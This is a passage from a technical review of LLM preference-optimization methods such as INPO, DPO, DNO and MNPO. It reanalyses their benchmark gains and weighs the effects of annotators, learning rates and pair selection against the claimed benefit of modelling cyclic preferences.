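| Arena-Hard | Iterative DPO | 24.2 | 29.6 | +5.4 |
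| | INPO | 34.7 | 37.8 | +3.1 |
| | *INPO's lead* | +10.5 | +8.2 | −2.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the highest score is 14.3 points above the lowest. Switching from iterative DPO to INPO under the reward model adds 9.3 points, and switching the annotator from the reward model to the preference model under DPO adds 0.2. The remaining 4.8 points are an interaction, meaning that the preference model helped INPO more than it helped DPO. On Arena-Hard, the gap is 13.6 points, with 10.5 from the method, 5.4 from the annotator and −2.3 from the interaction. Averaged over both annotators, switching the method adds 11.7 points on AlpacaEval and 9.4 on Arena-Hard. Averaged over both methods, switching the annotator adds 2.6 and 4.3.

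So about two thirds of INPO's AlpacaEval lead appears with labels that cannot contain a cycle, and its Arena-Hard lead is actually larger with those labels. (On MT-Bench, INPO leads by 0.05 with the reward model and 0.14 with the preference model, on a ten-point scale.)

If INPO's special strength were handling cycles, the interaction should be positive, because only the preference model can introduce cycles. It is 4.8 on AlpacaEval and −2.3 on Arena-Hard. Each interaction combines the noise in four scores, and Zhang and colleagues don't report repeat runs. In a later study that trained INPO three times per setting, Arena-Hard scores varied by about 2 points or more between runs, which would give an interaction a typical error of at least 4 points. The Arena-Hard result could therefore easily be noise, but the AlpacaEval result might not be, because scores varied less on that benchmark.

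### Generality or accuracy

Zhang and colleagues credit the higher scores under the preference model to dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, but their preference model may simply have been the more accurate annotator.

Dong and colleagues compared a preference model with a reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The preference model was right on 94.7% of the reasoning pairs and the reward model on 86.4%. In the other three categories, they were within 2 points of each other, and the reward model was slightly ahead on ordinary chat. The reasoning pairs involve mathematics and code, where one answer is correct and the other isn't, so a scalar score can represent the difference. The preference model probably does better because it takes both solutions as input and can compare them.

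This explanation fits the results for iterative DPO, where the preference model added 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are mostly technical, and almost nothing on AlpacaEval. It doesn't explain why INPO gained 5.0 points on AlpacaEval, which remains the best evidence in the table for Zhang and colleagues' interpretation.

But a gain of that size doesn't require cyclic preferences. When Dong and colleagues replaced their own reward model with UltraRM-13B, another scalar model, iterative DPO's AlpacaEval score fell from 31.3 to 20.7. That drop is twice the gain from INPO's switch to a preference model, though neither reward model can represent cyclic preferences.

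The switch also changed how Zhang and colleagues chose pairs. With the reward model, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses instead of running the knockout tournament they used with the preference model. The tournament's final check drops any pair whose loser beats its winner, which removes some of the clearest cycles before training. If INPO's extra 5 points came from cycles, they came from those that remained.

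SPPO's uneven results are another reason to doubt that modelling preferences as a game gives a general advantage. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO only with the preference model because it needs pairwise scores, although they could also have computed those from the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Using the same preference model as INPO, SPPO scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval, 4.3 points above iterative DPO, and 29.2 on Arena-Hard, 0.4 points below it.

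### How strong was the DPO baseline?

INPO had a tuning advantage over iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues tried five learning rates for INPO, equivalent to 10, 100, 133, 200 and 500 in the convention used here, and chose 200. For iterative DPO, they followed Dong and colleagues' recipe, which sets $\beta = 0.1$ and keeps the supervised model as a fixed reference, and they describe no search over $\beta$.

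Zhang and colleagues' version of the recipe also did worse than the original. It scored 28.3 on AlpacaEval and 24.2 on Arena-Hard, while Dong and colleagues reported 31.3 and 29.1 for their own model. Compared with Dong and colleagues' scores, INPO's lead under the reward model falls to 6.3 and 5.6 points.

Even that may be generous, because the two papers disagree about the starting model. Dong and colleagues gave it 10.2 on AlpacaEval, while Zhang and colleagues gave what they describe as the same model 16.0. The gains over the starting model, each measured within one paper, look like this:

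| Run, all with a reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Dong and colleagues | +21.1 | +23.5 | +0.77 |
| Iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues | +12.3 | +14.0 | +0.70 |
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | +21.6 | +24.5 | +0.75 |

By this measure, the original iterative DPO run improved its model about as much as INPO did. I wouldn't put much weight on how close the gains are, since a point gained from 10 isn't equivalent to a point gained from 16, and scores also depend on the judge's configuration. Dong and colleagues found that their model's score rose from 31.3 to 37.2 under another GPT-4 configuration. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute the full 9.3 points to INPO's loss.

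Dong and colleagues also mention that models trained this way could score higher, reaching 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, with other starting checkpoints and more passes over the data. The AlpacaEval score is above INPO's best, and the Arena-Hard score is between INPO's two. However, these models did significantly worse on academic benchmarks. Dong and colleagues chose a more moderate model after people had checked its answers to some test prompts.

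INPO reached 42.6 without that drawback. With the preference model, it averaged 60.0 on six academic benchmarks, compared with 58.8 for iterative DPO and 55.5 for the starting model. Most of its lead over DPO came from two tests, one of following explicit instructions and one of truthfulness.

Changing the reward can also greatly affect iterative DPO's benchmark scores. Dong and colleagues subtracted a small per-character penalty from the reward before choosing the pairs. This shortened responses by about two fifths and raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.3 to 38.1, slightly above INPO's score with a reward model. The Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1, so this isn't evidence of a better model overall. But it shows that adding one term to the reward, with the loss unchanged, can raise the score on one benchmark by about 7 points.

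### The pull towards the original model

INPO differs from this DPO baseline in both its loss and its reference policy, which blends the original model (one third) with the current policy (two thirds). To find out what the original model contributed, Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, which leaves the current policy as the only reference.

| Annotator | INPO without the penalty: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | INPO with the penalty: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
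|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 37.8 |

The penalty adds 1.0 to 2.2 points. Without it, INPO still leads iterative DPO by 7.1 points on AlpacaEval and 9.4 on Arena-Hard under the reward model. Most of the lead must therefore come from the squared loss, the tuning, or resetting the reference each round.

INPO without the penalty has the same loss as the iterative IPO baseline in the SPPO experiments. That baseline finished 2.2 points below iterative DPO, whereas INPO without the penalty finished 13.1 points above it in the INPO experiments. Both comparisons used a preference model, but the starting models, annotators and prompts differed. The loss was also a baseline in the SPPO paper, but part of the proposed method in the INPO paper, where its learning rate was carefully chosen. The 15-point difference is strong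 evidence that the settings matter at least as much as the loss.

INPO's lead was also smaller when training started from a better model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, the AlpacaEval scores were 35.4 for iterative DPO, 39.2 for SPPO and 41.8 for INPO. On Arena-Hard they were 37.1, 37.9 and 42.5. INPO's lead over iterative DPO shrank from 14.1 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and from 8.2 to 5.4 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training leaves less room for improvement. INPO reached about 42% on AlpacaEval from either starting model, while iterative DPO scored 7 points higher when it started from the better model than when it started from the other.

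### Three runs per setting, with a different reward model

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* measures the gains more carefully. Like most work on these methods, it cites non-transitive preferences as a reason to use a game, but the feedback in its experiments comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model. It runs each method three times and reports standard deviations. Each run trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round.

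The reward-based baseline was XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the original model, which encourages the policy to try new responses. It assumes a Bradley–Terry reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* leaves general preference models to future work.

The study also tested its own method, DENPO, which changes INPO in two ways. An extra term raises the likelihood of the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update close to the last policy. A separate "explorer" policy supplies one response in each pair, favouring responses that the latest update made more likely. The study added the explorer because INPO trains only on responses the policy already tends to write, so in the worst case the number of samples it needs provably grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. Iterative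 DPO has the same problem under a scalar reward, so the explorer is not a fix for cyclic preferences.

| Method | Learning rate $\eta$ | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.61 | 36.40 |
| XPO | – | 40.75 ± 0.59 | 45.33 ± 2.57 |
| INPO | 133 (default) | 45.81 ± 0.52 | 50.83 ± 1.85 |
| INPO | 267 | 44.15 ± 1.82 | 48.57 ± 2.03 |
| INPO | 533 | 39.61 ± 1.82 | 38.70 ± 2.36 |
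| INPO | 1,067 | 26.77 ± 1.62 | 17.67 ± 5.39 |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.29 ± 0.84 | 50.70 ± 2.08 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.93 ± 1.49 | 55.10 ± 2.17 |

INPO at its default setting beats XPO by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval. That is about eleven times the standard error of the difference, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Cycles in the labels can't explain it either, because the labels come from a transitive reward model.

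The data could still explain INPO's advantage over XPO. INPO drew eight responses per prompt from the current policy, while XPO drew eight from the current policy and eight from the original model. The original model's responses fall behind as training goes on, so XPO's pairs probably include many easy contrasts between the two models' responses. XPO also has an exploration term, which plain iterative DPO lacks. The result shows that INPO's whole procedure beat XPO's under a transitive reward, but separating the effect of the game formulation from that of the data would require an iterative DPO run on INPO's own samples.

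The learning rate matters more than the choice of method. Raising it to four times the default puts INPO below XPO, and raising it to eight times the default puts INPO below the untrained model on every benchmark in every run. (The study lists $1/\eta$, which is one eighth of its default in the latter case.) At the three higher rates, the original model also made up two thirds of the reference blend instead of one third, but this did not prevent the collapse. The study tried four learning rates for INPO, and the default was the best of them. It reports only one configuration of XPO, so XPO had no comparable chance to improve.

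DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. At INPO's default learning rate, though, DENPO scores slightly lower than INPO on AlpacaEval and matches it on Arena-Hard. DENPO's main benefit is that it makes large learning rates usable.

### Several players and one reward model

Wu, Huang and colleagues argue for Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), their game with several opponents, by saying that real preferences are diverse and non-transitive. But for the main version, they trained Gemma-2-9B-it on labels from ArmoRM, another scalar reward model, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results.

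| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO's gains over DPO, 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 6.6 on Arena-Hard, are therefore further gains under transitive feedback. They are weaker evidence for the game formulation than INPO's gains, because the DPO baseline appears to be offline. Wu, Huang and colleagues ran it with Hugging Face's standard DPO trainer, don't mention sampling new responses for it, and list DPO among the offline methods in their overview. MNPO sampled new responses from its current policy in later rounds, so some or all of its lead could come from that newer data.

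INPO had the same advantage and still beat DPO by only 1.7 points on AlpacaEval. SimPO, which is offline like DPO, came within a point of INPO. In three repeat runs of each method, INPO's average lead over DPO ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 points depending on which of three GPT models acted as judge. These gains are small for a method that combines a game with online data, and far below Zhang and colleagues' 14.1 points.

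The extra players are also less like opponents than the word "player" suggests. In the practical algorithm, both responses in each pair come from the current policy, and the reward model determines which one wins. The older policies enter only through the reference, which is a weighted blend of past versions. A scalar reward ranks two responses the same way regardless of the opponent, so adding a player amounts to adding another policy to the blend.

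In an experiment on the number of players, AlpacaEval scores were 53.32 with one player, 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. The two-player version, which uses a single past policy as its reference, scored within 0.01 points of the DPO baseline. The largest gain, 2.93 points, came from blending a second past policy into the reference. Wu, Huang and colleagues chose the blend weights from a grid of six values and the learning rate from five.

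A second version trained three policies, each with its own reward model. Their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 56.0 to 59.6. A majority vote among three reward models can produce cyclic preferences, but each policy was trained on labels from only one model, so its labels were never cyclic.

### What a win rate could add without cycles

The three-response example from Munos and colleagues showed that maximizing a win rate and maximizing a score can lead to different policies even without cycles. This happens because the win rate levels off as the score rises. Against a response that scores 0, a response that scores 3 wins 95.3% of the time, and one that scores 6 wins 99.8%. Going from 3 to 6 increases the score as much as going from 0 to 3, but it raises the win rate by only 4.5 percentage points instead of 45.3.

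The effect on the policy can be large. Suppose both objectives have a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, and the win rate is multiplied by four so that it changes at the same rate as the score near even odds. Maximizing the score then multiplies the odds of the better response over the good one by $e^3$, or about 20, while maximizing the win rate multiplies them by about 1.2.

Optimizing win rate instead of raw reward might curb over-optimization. A reward model's mistakes do the most damage at very high scores, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the model can get a huge score for a poor response. Win rate cannot exceed 100%, so once a response beats nearly all others, inflating its score further adds little.

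Self-play weakens this protection because the opponent improves too. Once the policy usually gives responses that score 3, a response that scores 6 wins 95.3% of its comparisons with them, so the incentive to seek higher scores returns. A penalty tied to the original model sets a permanent limit. At the Nash policy of the penalized game, the odds of one response over another can be at most $e^{1/\tau}$ times their original odds, whatever their scores. But with INPO's settings, $1/\tau$ is 600, so the limit is far too loose to matter.

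In theory, a loss that uses only win/loss labels can also have this benefit. If the annotator draws each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the response scoring 3 loses about one comparison in 21 to a policy that scores 0, and the response scoring 6 loses about one in 400. INPO gives every label the same target, so its net push towards the response scoring 6 is only about 10% stronger than its push towards the response scoring 3. DPO fitted to unlimited labels of this kind would recover the full scores of 3 and 6. With a single pair per prompt, though, DPO has little chance of distinguishing a loss rate of one in 21 from one in 400.

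In the actual reward-model runs, Zhang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both treated the highest-scoring response as the certain winner. INPO and iterative DPO therefore treat a lead of 0.1 the same as a lead of 10, which protects both from some of the effects of inflated scores. But both are still more likely to select a response as the winner if its score is inflated. Because these effects apply to both methods, the levelling-off of win rates can't explain why INPO beat iterative DPO under a reward model. It would better explain an advantage over reinforcement learning on the raw scores, or an advantage for a method like SPPO if it took its win rates from a reward model.

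The two losses differ in how quickly their gradients shrink on a pair that the policy already orders correctly. DPO's gradient with respect to the gap between the two log-ratios fades as the gap grows, at a rate set by $\beta$. INPO's falls linearly and reaches zero at the target, which is a gap of 100 with the chosen learning rate. The table shows each gradient relative to its value at a gap of zero.

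| Gap in log-ratios | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | INPO, $\eta = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 90% |
| 30 | 9% | 70% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% |

So with these settings, DPO levels off earlier than INPO. The difference in references adds to this. DPO measures the gap from the original model, so it counts all the change built up in earlier rounds, while INPO's blended reference counts only a third of it. INPO may have moved its policy further than a conservative baseline did. That would fit Dong and colleagues' remark that more training produced much higher scores, and the collapse of INPO at large learning rates, where the policy presumably went too far. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far either policy moved. Running iterative DPO on the same reward-model pairs with several values of $\beta$, and with the reference reset each round, would test this directly.

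INPO shows little sign of resisting over-optimization over a longer run. The Skywork study continued one INPO run at the default learning rate to a sixth round. The run's AlpacaEval score fell from 45.2 at an earlier checkpoint to 37.8 by the end, and its Arena-Hard score fell from a peak of 51.8 to 33.8, below the untrained model's 36.4. The study didn't continue XPO for as long, so a reward-based method might have declined just as much.

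## Teacher responses, annotator strength and pair selection

INPO kept most of its lead when a scalar reward model supplied the labels, but changing the annotator or the training pairs can also shift scores by itself, sometimes more than changing the loss does. DNO is the best case for measuring this because its practical version uses the DPO loss, so it differs from other iterative DPO runs mainly in how it builds its pairs.

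### One round of DNO

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral-7B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They divided about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round. A round has five steps:

1. The current policy generates five responses to each prompt. A sixth comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which acts as a teacher.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rates all six responses together, using a rubric worth up to six points.
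3. Any response that scores 5 or 6 can win a pair. The loser must score at least two points less, or one point less if the winner came from the policy. Every combination that meets these conditions becomes a pair.
4. Some older pairs join the new ones: at most 30% of the previous round's training pairs, 15% of those from the round before, and so on.
5. The policy trains on the mixture for one pass with the DPO loss.

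The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for DNO and its baselines, all trained from the same model.

| Method | Training data | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.76 | 6.99 |
| Supervised training | GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 11.62 | 7.96 |
| SPIN | Fresh pairs, teacher always wins, no ratings | 16.18 | 16.13 |
| DNO-Lookahead | DNO's pairs from all rounds, shuffled | 18.58 | 18.28 |
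| Offline DPO | UltraFeedback's own responses and ratings | 19.49 | 18.22 |
| DNO-Restrictive | Fresh rated pairs, only those the teacher wins | 21.61 | 19.21 |
| DNO | Fresh rated pairs, any winner | 22.59 | 24.97 |

DNO's 3.1-point lead over offline DPO reflects more than the difference in sampling. The offline run trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models and whose ratings come from a different procedure. It made four passes over about 42,000 pairs, while DNO made one pass over roughly 214,000 new pairs and some old ones, and reset its reference model every round.

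DNO-Lookahead is a better test of freshness because it used DNO's own pairs, including the teacher's responses. Rosset and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the starting model on them in one offline pass. The resulting model scored 4.0 points below DNO, consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that shuffled online data lose much of their value. However, it scored higher than DNO on MT-Bench (7.70 versus 7.48).

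SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) also used fresh responses but scored 6.4 points lower than DNO. DNO-Restrictive, which uses GPT-4 Turbo's ratings to remove pairs in which the teacher's response isn't clearly better, scored 5.4 points higher than SPIN. DNO also lets the policy's own responses win, which adds only the remaining point, although it adds 5.8 points to the raw win rate. DNO-Restrictive had 70,000 new pairs, a third as many as DNO, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference between them.

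Supervised training on GPT-4 Turbo's responses added only 0.9 points, but Sharma and colleagues, whose work Tsai and colleagues cite, found that supervised training on GPT-4's responses beat the AI-feedback methods they studied. Every online run in the table includes the teacher's responses, so these results can't show how much those responses contribute.

DNO's best-known result, a rise from 7% to 33%, comes from a larger run with six rounds and ten times as many prompts in total. The 7% is a raw win rate, and the length-controlled score rose 22.3 points, from 10.8% to 33.1%. After three rounds, the larger run scored 21.8%, slightly below the smaller run, despite using five times as many prompts per round, so its advantage came entirely from the later rounds.

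### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys reimplemented practical DNO from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, with GPT-4o as both teacher and annotator. GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent, so the length-controlled win rates below aren't comparable with those from the standard benchmark.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
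|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 | 6.77 |
| Supervised training on UltraFeedback | 33.73 | 5.37 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02 | 7.05 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.01 | 9.94 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57 | 13.62 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32 | 18.44 |

DNO's gains therefore carry over to other models and another teacher. For Llama, more than half of the 13.6-point gain came in the first round, when the policy's responses still came from the starting model. That round amounts to a single pass of DPO on the model's own responses, the teacher's responses and new ratings, so its gain doesn't depend on repeated sampling. After that round, Llama already scored 2.0 points above offline DPO. Mistral gained most in the later rounds.

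Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the procedure for Llama, using a separate configuration in which full DNO scored 43.90.

| Change | Length-controlled | Difference | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full DNO) | 43.90 | – | 41.77 |
| No teacher responses | 36.97 | −6.93 | 40.91 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.17 | −8.73 | 41.99 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 37.98 | −5.92 | 38.62 |
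| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | −8.90 | 41.61 |

The run without earlier pairs started from a supervised checkpoint, unlike the full run in the table. A DNO run from the same kind of checkpoint scored 44.92, and removing earlier pairs lowered that score by 9.92 points.

Each change removes about half or more of the full procedure's 12.2-point gain, but the losses can't be added up, because those from removing teacher responses and earlier pairs already sum to more than the whole gain. The losses also depend heavily on the length correction. Removing the teacher's responses lowered the raw win rate by only 0.9 points, and making the teacher always win slightly raised it.

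Earlier pairs have a surprisingly large effect for such a small share of the data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without these pairs may return to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalized, but they did not check responses for this. The effect could also come from the earlier opponents that old pairs bring in, but the result doesn't favour that explanation over the simpler one that repeating older examples prevents forgetting.

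They ran every configuration once, in the second half of 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026. An accidental comparison suggests how far such runs can differ. In separate experiments on rating margins, they used different scripts to build pairs and train the policy. The run with the same two-point margin as full DNO scored 37.72, which is 6.2 points below full DNO and nearly as large a drop as removing the teacher caused. The scripts' cap of 2,000 training steps per round seems an unlikely cause, because at 32 pairs per step it allows 64,000 pairs and the run selected only 55,402. The remaining explanations are other differences in the code or chance.

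### DNO without a teacher

Without teacher responses, DNO is a form of online DPO in which GPT-4o rates several of the policy's own responses. This version scores 36.97, almost the same as offline DPO's 37.02. Taken at face value, this would mean that fresh sampling added nothing and that DNO's advantage came from the teacher's responses.

Tsai and colleagues warn against that reading because the two runs used different data and training budgets. Offline DPO made three passes over pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from 17 models, including GPT-4. The run without a teacher trained only on its own responses and made one pass over each round's pairs. Fresh sampling could have raised its score by several points while weaker responses lowered it by just as much.

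They suggest two experiments. The first would repeat offline DPO with the training budget of the ablation runs, to check whether the budget explains the similar scores. The second would train DPO offline on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same starting model, number of updates, selection rule, prompts and teacher responses as full DNO. Any remaining advantage for full DNO would come from sampling again in later rounds. Rosset and colleagues' Lookahead run is close to the second experiment, but its pairs came from all three rounds.

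The baselines that Tsai and colleagues label SPPO and online DPO don't help answer the question either. They scored 31.28 and 29.92, both below the untrained model's 31.71, and Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method. They tuned the baselines only by choosing between two learning rates, although learning rate alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points in their experiments. Two versions of online DPO, this baseline and DNO without a teacher, also ended 7 points apart.

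### Which pairs matter

The number of samples per prompt made little difference. With one, three, five and seven samples, DNO scored 44.90, 45.96, 43.90 and 44.15, a range of 2.1 points, even though the number of selected pairs varied tenfold.

The one-sample run involves no self-play, because the policy gives only one response per prompt and every new pair must compare that response with the teacher's. It still scored a point higher than the standard version, which uses five samples. The run without a teacher compared the policy only with itself and lost 6.9 points. These results suggest that comparisons with GPT-4o matter more than self-play in this pipeline, though each comes from a single run.

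Teacher responses probably help most at the start. In Llama's first round, GPT-4o, the teacher, gave its own responses an average rating of 4.86 and the policy's 3.28. The averages were nearly equal in the second round, and the policy's was 0.26 higher in the third. Over the same rounds, GPT-4o's share of winning responses fell from 51% to 28%.

An experiment with ordinary DPO supports mixing a model's own responses with those of other models. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 pairs and varied one part of the data at a time. Pairing the model's own responses with other models' responses gave an average score across several benchmarks that was 2.6 points higher than using only its own responses and 1.4 points higher than using only the others'.

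Which source supplied the winners mattered far more than the mixture. With winners from both sources, the model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when its own responses won every pair, and to 15.9, below the untrained model's 16.9, when the other models' responses always won. He and colleagues suspect that when one source always wins, the model learns to reduce the loss by recognizing the source instead of judging quality. This would also explain why DNO suffers when the teacher always wins. DNO-Restrictive still improved on its starting model, though, so one-sided pairs don't always cause a collapse.

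Evidence on rating margins is mixed. When Rosset and colleagues removed the third of UltraFeedback's pairs with the closest ratings, the raw win rate after one pass of offline DPO rose from 9.6% to 11.6%. In He and colleagues' experiments, pairs with margins of 2 or 3 on a scale of 0 to 9 outperformed pairs with a margin of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with margins of 4 or more by 5.4 points. Tsai and colleagues found no clear trend as they raised the minimum margin from one to five. Scores stayed between 36.6 and 39.0, while the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815.

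He and colleagues kept the datasets about the same size, so their comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the margin. In Tsai and colleagues' sweep, raising the minimum margin also reduced the amount of data and left the losing responses with much lower ratings. The DPO loss doesn't use the size of the rating gap, and at the start of each round, when the policy equals its reference, it gives every pair the same weight.

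He and colleagues also found that pairs of good responses are more useful than pairs of poor ones with the same score gap. Pairs whose winners scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose winners scored 6 or less. A stronger teacher could help in the same way, by raising the quality of the winners without changing the game.

### How much a better annotator adds

Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the annotator with a larger model from the policy's own family.

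| Policy | Start | GPT-4o as annotator | Larger open model as annotator | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.71 | 45.32 | 40.13 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.77 | 18.44 | 16.30 (Mistral Large 2) | 82% |

So DNO doesn't need a proprietary model for its ratings. The results are harder to interpret as a measure of annotator quality, because GPT-4o also judged the final scores, and its advantage may partly reflect agreement between its ratings and its judgments. It is also unclear from the records which model wrote the teacher responses in the open-model runs, so a change of teacher may account for some of the difference. When the opponent was an older GPT-4, the Llama policy kept only 45% of the gain, while the Mistral policy did as well as it had with GPT-4o's ratings.

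*SimPO* (2024) makes a broader comparison. Its main experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used PairRM, SPPO's annotator, to rank the model's own responses. A later update replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a larger scalar reward model. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates.

| Loss | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 |
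| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |

All nine losses in the comparison improved with the better annotator, by 1.0 to 11.2 points, and all nine also improved on Arena-Hard. That annotator cannot represent cyclic preferences. Its labels also narrowed the gap between DPO and IPO from 4.7 points to 1.4. SPPO's small lead over iterative DPO also came with labels from PairRM, the weaker annotator, and a loss that looks better with a weak annotator may lose much of its advantage with a strong one.

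Even this effect is no larger than the effect of changing the learning rate, an ordinary training setting. Halving the rate lowered the SimPO run's score from 53.7 to 44.6. The higher rate, however, reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 77.0% to 57.4%.

An annotator's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't fully predict how useful it will be in training. He et al. compared a scalar reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0 when prompted to grade responses. DPO did 1.4 points better on average with Llama as the annotator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch during online training. A policy rewarded by a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Which annotator is better can therefore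 depend on how long training lasts.

### Pairwise and scalar annotators

The switch from PairRM to ArmoRM changed the annotator's size and training as well as its format. He and colleagues isolated the format by using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both kinds of annotator. DPO averaged 43.5 over five benchmarks when Llama graded responses one at a time and 41.5 when it graded them side by side, with the same prompts and number of pairs. Averaging over both orders of presentation limited position bias. Adding guidelines or explanations to the pairwise prompt made little difference, and detailed guidelines made the results worse. Only the side-by-side format can produce cyclic judgements, but any benefit from this was too small to make up for the format's other disadvantages.

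Pairwise annotators have nevertheless become common in reinforcement learning for tasks with no checkable answer. The policy generates a group of responses, an annotator compares them, and the comparisons determine each response's reward. In the simplest form, a response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats, as in SPO. These systems therefore use a self-play reward even when their developers don't mention a game.

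Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, so developers use several shortcuts. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares each response with one drawn at random from the same group. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Its annotator also scores each response individually, so the training signal is partly scalar. For a later model, NVIDIA returned to comparing all pairs to improve the signal (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). *ArenaRL* (2026) treats the full round robin as a gold standard but trains with tournaments that need fewer comparisons.

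An image-generation study separates the reward from the annotator most clearly. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, generating eight images per prompt. One run maximized the scores of a scalar reward model. A second used the same scores only to rank the images, and rewarded each image with its win rate within the group. A third also used win rates as rewards, but took them from a separate pairwise model.

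| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scalar score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rate from the same scalar scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rate from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Changing from scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how well images match prompts. Changing the annotator added another 5.1. On GenEval, an outside benchmark, the two changes added 0.9 and 2.4 points. The first change cannot involve cyclic preferences, so its gain is what a win-rate objective adds when preferences are transitive, which was a small part of the total gain in this experiment.

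Wang and colleagues consider the objective more important. Training to maximize scores gradually made the images unnaturally dark, and training on win rates computed from the same scores largely prevented this. They explain that GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so when all eight images have similar scores, tiny differences become strong training signals.

Win rates don't really remove that problem. Eight images with distinct scores always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores are. After GRPO's division, every such group gets the same eight training signals, from −1.53 to +1.53. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. If one image scores slightly above seven that are almost tied, score-based GRPO gives it a signal of about 2.65, while the win-rate version never exceeds 1.53. That limit might explain the smaller drift towards dark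 images.

### Accuracy without cycles

The 5.1 points from the pairwise annotator could come from better judgement, from representing cycles, or from both. The annotators also differ in more than format, because only the pairwise model reasons before choosing. Wang and colleagues tested how sensitive training is to errors by randomly reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals can create false cycles as well as wrong rankings, so training was fairly robust to both.

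If three responses in a group form a cycle, each wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same win-rate reward, as they would in a tie. The exception is when the group contains more copies of one response than of the others. A pairwise annotator can therefore improve a group's rewards just by ranking the responses more accurately.

An apparent cycle may also be an error. An annotator that always chose the first response it saw would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if each pair appeared in that order. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports a less extreme order effect in Qwen3.5-9B, which, as a pairwise judge of images, gave inconsistent verdicts in 54.7% of cases when the order changed, although its accuracy was similar in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) handles this problem by making each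 comparison in both orders and dropping ties from training.

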